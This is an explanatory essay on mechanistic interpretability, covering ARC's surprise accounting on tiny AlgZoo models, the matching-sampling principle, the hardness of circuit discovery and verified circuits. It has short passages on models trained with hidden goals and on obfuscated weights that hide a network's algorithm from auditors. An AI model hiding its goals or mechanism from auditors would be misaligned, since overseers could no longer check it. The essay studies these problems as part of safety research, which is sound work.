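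Suppose the inputs to the max network are two different whole numbers from 1 to 64, and we start by giving the network even odds of being right on each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. If we run it on all of them, each correct answer adds one bit of surprise, for a total of 4,032 bits. If we instead read its nine weights, and each could equally well have been 1, −1, ½ or −½, each weight adds 2 bits, for a total of 18 bits. We can then use algebra to show that the network is right on every pair, which adds no further surprise. The difference between 4,032 and 18 quantifies the objection that an exhaustive check is a long list of coincidences.

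ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Someone who built the max network by choosing each of its nine weights from four values made 18 bits of choices, so the 18-bit explanation meets this standard. The derivation through z = a + x2 also meets it because it uses the same nine weights, so surprise accounting is no better than proof length at identifying the causal route.

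### A model with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the smallest model that ARC works through, the list has only two numbers, x0 and x1, so the task is to find the smaller one. The model reads the numbers one at a time and updates two hidden units, h, which start at zero:

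h_new = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

It then multiplies h by a third table of weights, W_oh, to get a score for each position, and picks the position with the higher score. W_hi has two weights and the other tables have four each.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. After it reads both numbers, its hidden units equal ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1), the same pair as units a and b in the max network. The trained model is less tidy and errs about once in 13,000 tries on normally distributed inputs.

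To explain this, let Δ be the score for x1's position minus the score for x0's. The model is right if Δ is positive whenever x0 is larger and negative whenever x1 is larger. The ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

Δ = p x0 − q x1

for some positive p and q. In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of p and q is larger. The other two wedges contain the line x0 = x1, where the right answer changes, so p and q must be almost equal there.

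| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each weight in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of p and q is larger in four wedges | 4 bits |
| That p and q agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | about 22 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

The model is wrong only on inputs between the line x0 = x1 and the nearby line where Δ is zero. These make up about 1 in 13,000 inputs (1 in 2π × 2¹¹), which is very close to the measured error rate. Almost no surprise remains, and sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as closely.

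We have to judge whether 40 bits is few enough, because nobody measured how many bits of optimisation the training applied. ARC considers 40 plausible, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. The only firm limit is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes up 32 bits. The count also depends on what we expected beforehand, so a sign counts as one bit only if both signs seemed equally likely.

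### Where the understanding runs out

Checking every wedge would not work for a deep network, because the number of wedges can grow exponentially with depth. Even for a model with 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of that than it is for the smaller one.

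The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. Two of its units, which we can call u and v, approximately follow these rules when the model reads a new number x:

- u_new = u + v
- v_new = ReLU(x − u − v)

On the list 3, 5, 2, the pair (u, v) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). The sum u + v is always the largest number so far, and v is the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. This works because ReLU(x − y) + y is the larger of x and y. The rival account of the max network, z = a + x2, relied on the same identity, but here the weights actually implement it.

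Three more units compare the latest number with the largest so far, but two of them leave out one earlier number when finding the largest. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-unit model that is right 99% of the time.

In much of interpretability research, this would count as good progress towards finding a mechanism. By ARC's standard it is incomplete, because nobody has been able to derive the 95.3% figure from it. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC does not yet understand, and the errors in the approximate rules grow as the units become more complex. ARC has made this model an open challenge and would regard even an estimate that only matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

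### The matching sampling principle

ARC now focuses on comparisons with sampling, which are easier to carry out than surprise accounting and closer to the intended use. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by running the whole model would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

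ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that knowing a network's structure is always at least as good as sampling it. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, and let π be an explanation whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. In a first version of the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a π, such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

- **Time:** G runs in at most a constant times Time(M_θ) / ε².
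- **Error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions are based on running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging its outputs. This takes Time(M_θ) / ε², and the expected squared error is ε² times the variance. For the max network, the estimate from averages and covariances was 0.6633, or 0.0033 too low. Sampling would need about 5,000 runs to get a typical error that small.

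This version doesn't work, because the explanation can simply contain the answer. For the max network, π could be "2/3", and G could print it. ARC's solution is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and the error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

In the max network, let x1 be the context and x2 the remainder. The right answer is (1 + x1²) / 2, which changes with x1. An estimator that always outputs 2/3 therefore does worse than one that samples just two values of x2, with an average squared error of 1/45 rather than 1/60. For a large network, π is far too short to list the answers for all contexts.

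However, π could still be the formula (1 + x1²) / 2, which is right for every context but includes none of the hidden units. Random contexts prevent an explanation from just storing one answer, but they don't guarantee that it describes what happens inside the network.

ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks any advantage of sampling must come from something the explanation left out. Suppose a logic circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although treating its gates as independent predicts 50%. The gap may exist because several gates use the same input. For example, "(A and B) and (B and C)" is true for 1/8 of inputs, not the 1/16 that independence predicts, and π can include the fact that B appears twice. Or the circuit may depend on only ten input bits and happen to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. Then there is nothing more to explain, so π should identify the ten bits and G should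 use its time to check the cases. If G had time for only 512 of them, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that G can match sampling in general.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In another version of the principle, a second program therefore builds π while the network trains, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, producing a network and its explanation would take twice as much computation as producing the network alone.

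### What counts as mechanistic

ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Sampling meets the time and error conditions on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third condition, which requires a mechanistic method. Applying the principle therefore depends on researchers' judgement of what counts as mechanistic.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center suggests a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, even for a single part of the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, then under this rule, we can't assume they are correlated on other inputs. The worry is that training has selected the weights to look good on the inputs people check.

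His example is the Liouville function λ(i), which is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose we evaluate λ at m = 1,000 random points and get 1 at 520 of them and −1 at 480, for a sum of 40. A sampler divides by m and estimates the average as 40 / 1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that λ is equally often 1 and −1 and that its value at one point gives no information about its value at another. The unchecked points, about a million times as many, therefore still contribute zero, so the estimator divides the same 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. Both methods can choose points at random, and they differ only in whether the checked points change the estimate for the others.

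The mechanistic estimate is better here if λ behaves like a series of random signs, since the true average would typically be about 0.00003 in size. But the same method can fail badly. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 2ⁿ possible inputs and we check a hundred of them. A mechanistic estimator that started with an estimate of 0 has to return 100 / 2ⁿ. It can return the correct average, 1, only if someone explains why the output never changes.

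The same researcher wrote that the independence of λ's values was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which has since been proved. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies both the statement and the proof.

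What the theorem implies about λ is narrower than independence. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every δ > 0, there is a constant C such that

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ C × N^(1/2 + δ)

for all N. Random signs would also give a sum of roughly √N, so the values of λ cancel about as well as random signs do. Mathematicians could already prove that the average tends to zero, and the theorem adds how fast. It is not known to imply that different values are independent, or even that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are uncorrelated on average, which is part of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla. The proof therefore supports an estimate close to zero for the whole sum, but the presumption that one value tells us nothing about another remains a presumption.

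### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's clearest success is with networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* uses an improved form of cumulant propagation to predict a network's average output on normally distributed inputs. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the number of units in each layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly use ReLU.

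One improvement in the new method is that it treats repeated units separately. Two different units in a wide random network are only weakly related, so a rough formula for their covariance is good enough. But a unit is always strongly related to itself, so using the same formula for its variance leaves an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants of up to four units. It also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised it for real hardware.

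The advantage is greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, because the sample will probably not include the event. The mechanistic estimate was typically within 30% of the truth for probabilities a hundred times lower. ARC would need results like this to predict failures that nobody has observed.

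In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods, and ARC announced at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest networks have 32 layers of 256 units, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, so entrants must work at depths where ARC's own methods work poorly. AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and as "remarkably hard". Paul Christiano, who helped start this line of research, has returned to ARC as executive director.

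### Why trained networks are harder

In a wide random network, activations are close to normally distributed, so a few simple cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make particular relationships among many units important, and a method that tracks only those cumulants would miss them.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a program that updates the explanation after each training step, so that the explanation always lists the relationships worth tracking. Another idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, though ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated.

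So far, the inductive step is mostly a plan. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The ARC researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". I think this is a more serious gap than the missing definition of "mechanistic". ARC's methods can beat sampling on random networks, which have almost no learned structure to explain, but learned structure already causes problems in a model with only 432 parameters.

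### Facts that come from the data

ARC also directs readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, on the obstacles to its plans. One obstacle is deciding what an explanation may include as a brute fact, meaning a fact that is itself left unexplained. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data. They occurred together because of political history, so an explanation of the model has to include their co-occurrence as a brute fact. But if it can include any regularity this way, it could also include "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what ARC wants to explain.

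Requiring a deeper reason for everything would not work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A program searching for the best explanation of these facts might spend its time deriving Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use.

ARC currently separates the model from the source of its data. Researchers may use samples to learn about the data, such as how often people ask for homework help, because nothing has optimised the world's data to mislead them. But they must use the weights, not samples, to deduce how the model responds. For example, if we know that a network's inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, we can estimate that average from samples and then calculate the network's expected output.

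This draws a clearer line, but it also commits ARC to explaining everything on the model's side of it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* accepts the consequence that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The line may be hard to draw for real data. ARC has spent little time on this problem, and a model of the data detailed enough to be useful might itself be a large network that needs explaining.

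### Proof and statistics in one argument

A more basic objection is that heuristic arguments combine statistical models, such as those used to estimate the number of twin primes, with logic, such as that used to show that units a and b are never both positive, even though the two have little to do with each other. Simple statistical models often work well in mathematics, but that alone is no reason to expect a single formal language for both.

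The case for combining them is easier to see with programs. A program might output 0 on every input for two kinds of reason. Its last line might set the output to 0, in which case we can prove that the output is always 0. Or the output might depend on only three input bits, which leaves eight cases, and all eight would be 0 by chance one time in 256. Short programs output only 0 far more often than randomly chosen functions do, and a full explanation has to include both kinds of reason.

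The Riemann hypothesis also shows why ARC doesn't insist on proofs. A short program that searches for a counterexample and outputs 1 if it finds one will always output 0. The known proof of this takes 17 million lines, but ARC wants an explanation about as long as the program. The heuristic argument that λ behaves like random signs takes a few lines and gives the right answer, although without certainty.

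Such a language would have limits. Some true statements about programs have no proof in a given formal system, and someone can use cryptography to hide the reason for a program's behaviour. There is also no general rule for which parts of a computation to treat as independent, so anyone who presumes independence in a particular network has to justify it from the network's structure.

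## How hard it is to find and check a mechanism

Applying a definition of mechanism means finding a candidate, stating it and checking it. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, stating and checking the candidate are easy. It is a list of 26 heads, and a few runs per prompt are enough to measure its faithfulness. Finding it is much harder, because there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of the model's 144 heads.

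Other definitions make different steps difficult. In causal abstraction, the proposed algorithm may take only three lines to state, but there are far too many possible swaps to check them all. A heuristic argument may be as long as the list of the network's weights.

### The search for a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work of finding circuits grows with the size of the network. They looked at multilayer perceptrons (networks made of layers of ordinary units), such as the max network. Their basic problem starts with a network M, an input x and a number u. The task is to find a circuit C of at most u units that, without the rest of the network, gives the same output on x, so that C(x) = M(x).

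Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network unless P = NP. Few computer scientists expect P = NP to be true, since it would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

The proof shows that a fast way to find small circuits would also solve the clique problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Given a list of people and their friendships, the clique problem asks whether some k of them are all friends with each other. In outline, we turn the list into a network with:

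- a unit for each person, which is on for the input in question
- a unit for each friendship, which is on only if both friends' units are on
- an output that is on if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units are on, which is the number of pairs among k people

If the list has fewer than k(k − 1)/2 friendships, it can't contain k mutual friends. Otherwise the output is on, and we ask whether a circuit of at most k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden units can keep it on. Such a circuit needs at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units, so it can include at most k people. These people can have that many friendships only if there are exactly k of them and they are all friends with each other. For k = 10, a circuit of at most 55 hidden units can keep the output on exactly when the list contains ten mutual friends.

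This network has only two hidden layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. It also remains hard when the search is limited to very small circuits. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five units out of 1,000, and about 100,000 times as many if the network has 10,000 units. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out, for many of their problems, any algorithm whose running time rises steeply with the size of the circuit but only modestly with the size of the network, including when they limit other properties of the network or circuit.

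For the hard problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest size in exchange for more computing time. Using randomness or allowing failure on a few inputs does not make a fast algorithm possible. These results do not by themselves exclude a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

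So far the circuit has only had to work on one known input, which makes the problem local. In the global version, it has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a circuit is then hard, because it requires showing that the two never differ. Some global problems would probably stay hard even if every NP problem could be solved instantly. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between local and global problems helps explain why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail elsewhere.

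### What is easier to find

Finding a minimal circuit can be easier than finding the smallest one, depending on exactly how the problem is defined. A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it would work on its own, though a different circuit might be smaller.

| Request, for one known input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of at most u units | NP-complete |
| A minimal circuit of at most u units | NP-complete |
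| A minimal circuit of any size | Unknown |
| A quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Easy |

A quasi-minimal circuit only has to contain one known breaking point, meaning a unit whose removal makes the circuit fail. A binary search can find one by putting the units in any order and removing the first half. If the output stays the same, the search removes more units, and if it changes, the search removes fewer. Repeating this leaves a single unit whose removal changes the output. For a network of a million units, this takes about 20 checks.

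The result can include many unnecessary units. On the inputs 0.7 and 0.4, a search through the max network in the order a, b, c starts by removing a. This lowers the output to 0.55, so the search stops and keeps all three units, although b is 0 on this input and contributes nothing. The search takes little computation because its requirement is weak. Searching the units in a different order can give a different circuit.

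These hardness results are about the worst case. They imply that any fast algorithm fails on some networks, but those could be networks that training never produces, such as ones that encode puzzles about friendships. Programs often solve practical cases of NP-complete problems quickly. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about real circuit problems to assume they are easier, and that experiments suggest they are at least as hard as the theory predicts. Their evidence includes published circuits that failed stricter tests. But a circuit can also fail because the search method was poor or because the network has no small circuit for the behaviour, so these failures are weak evidence of how hard the search has to be.

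### Circuits with formal guarantees

Testing a circuit on sampled inputs doesn't show what it does on the inputs in between. A neural-network verifier is a program that can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used one to find circuits.

One way to check a proposed circuit is to join the network to a copy of itself in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, and feed both the same input. A verifier then has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a chosen range. For example, suppose we propose a and c as the circuit in the max network for inputs near (0.7, 0.4), with b set to 0 and a tolerance of 0.01. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, x1 is always larger than x2, so b is always 0 in the full network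 and the circuit matches it exactly. If each can vary by up to 0.2, the inputs could be (0.5, 0.6). Then b should be 0.1, and the circuit's output is 0.05 too low, which exceeds the tolerance, so the proof fails.

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four image networks by removing one part at a time, much as ACDC does. The parts were neurons in the digit network and filters in the other three, where a filter detects a pattern anywhere in an image. They compared checking each removal on sampled inputs with checking it using the verifier.

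| Network | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, sampling / verifier | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time per circuit with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

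Sampling took less than a second per circuit. All the verified circuits hold throughout their regions, and they are only slightly larger. But the regions are small, and each circuit covers only slight changes to three test images, which all belong to the same class in the three classification tasks. The guarantee does not extend to a fourth image of the same digit.

A second guarantee, from Hadad and colleagues, requires the circuit to work for any values that the parts outside it take when the network receives inputs from a continuous region, instead of setting those parts to zero or an average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement, depending on the network. The researcher no longer has to make an arbitrary choice of ablation value, but still has to choose the region.

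They also show when removing parts one at a time gives a truly minimal circuit. Suppose a network adds up three units:

- v1 = ReLU(x)
- v2 = −ReLU(x)
- v3 = x

The first two cancel, so the output is x. Removing any one unit changes the output for positive x, so the search keeps all three, but v3 alone would have been enough. This cannot happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together ensure this property under two conditions. The ablation region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the ablation region must also be the activation pattern of some input there. The second condition is hard to meet, and the max network does not meet it on the unit square, since a = 0.8 and c = 0.2 each occur there but never together.

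When adding parts to a circuit never breaks it, one can also find the smallest circuit without trying every combination. The method uses blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. A circuit has to include at least one part from every blocking set, and the smallest collection of parts that does so is the smallest circuit. In the max network with the extra copy a2, the minimal blocking sets are {b}, {c} and {a, a2}, so the smallest circuits are {a, b, c} and {a2, b, c}. Finding the smallest such collection is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it. Hadad and colleagues only looked for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit and sometimes the circuit itself.

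Verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs are limited to small models for similar reasons. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead designs small transformers so that a solver can check claims about their circuits. The solver can check whether irrelevant changes to the input leave a circuit's output unchanged, or whether a short symbolic rule describes the circuit exactly, and may return a counterexample if not. Because the network has to be designed for the method, this approach doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

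*Certified Circuits* scales further, to GPT-2 small, because it guarantees something else. It runs an ordinary search for circuits many times, each time on a random subset of the example inputs, and keeps the parts that the search selects in more than a share τ of the runs. If each example is left out with probability p, the decision to keep a part stays the same, with high confidence, under any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

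r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. The certificate addresses the complaint that circuits change when researchers paraphrase a few prompts. But a search method that makes the same mistake every time would get the same certificate, so a stable circuit still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

### Weights that hide their mechanism

Cryptography suggests a limit on finding mechanisms that better search methods could not overcome. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing its outputs. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which one a scrambled version came from. According to a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible for any program.

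Suppose we write two equally long programs that return the larger of two whole numbers, one using sum-and-gap and the other compare-and-select, and scramble one of them. Anyone could still read and change every step of the scrambled program, so the definition of causal abstraction would still apply to it. But no efficient analysis could reveal which algorithm we started with. A network's weights are also a program, so if someone scrambled them in this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network could reveal its original algorithm.

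Ordinary training has no obvious reason to scramble weights like this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still wants methods that would work in the worst case, so it plans to build the explanation while the network trains. If a model learned a chemical fact unknown to humans and could use it to cause harm, the explanation would include that fact, and an estimate of the risk could take it into account. The ARC researcher thinks that extracting everything a model knows from its finished weights would be "completely infeasible", but that doing so during training is probably possible.

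This avoids the obfuscation argument because the observer sees more than the final program. However, only people with access to the training run can use the method. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model would still face the original problem.

The same researcher sees a connection between watching a network's training and finding a short description of the network. AlphaZero learned board games without a training set, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights. Together they are a very short description of the network, but using it means repeating the whole training run. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He describes these ideas as half-baked.

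### Whether complete explanations are worth pursuing

Finding and checking a mechanism is hard enough that researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. In late 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach of working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for the real problem, such as uncovering a hidden goal deliberately trained into a model. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

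A pragmatic researcher doesn't need an agreed definition of mechanism, because they judge their work by success on the task. Adolfi and colleagues also call their view of mechanistic understanding pragmatic, though they aren't addressing this dispute. They want circuits that give short descriptions and allow precise prediction or control, and they set the philosophical question aside. The weakness of this standard is that false accounts, such as z = a + x2 or a parasite feature, can also be useful. A proxy task would expose such an account only if it included the cases where the account fails.

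ARC takes the ambitious side, arguing that the field has put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It thinks one likely reason is confusion about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean, and it defines both using mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC regards understanding AlgZoo's small models as practically a prerequisite for understanding large ones completely.

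If researchers cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, one side can argue that they have neglected the basics, and the other that complete explanations of models with billions of parameters are out of reach. ARC allows for the second possibility, since it hopes AlgZoo will either spur progress or help the field recognise how large the challenge is.

The two positions are also closer in practice than their names suggest. ARC says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability", since people need not be able to understand its explanations. Its usual test, comparison with sampling, is as measurable as any proxy task. ARC also expects that even partial success could help estimate the risk of rare failures.
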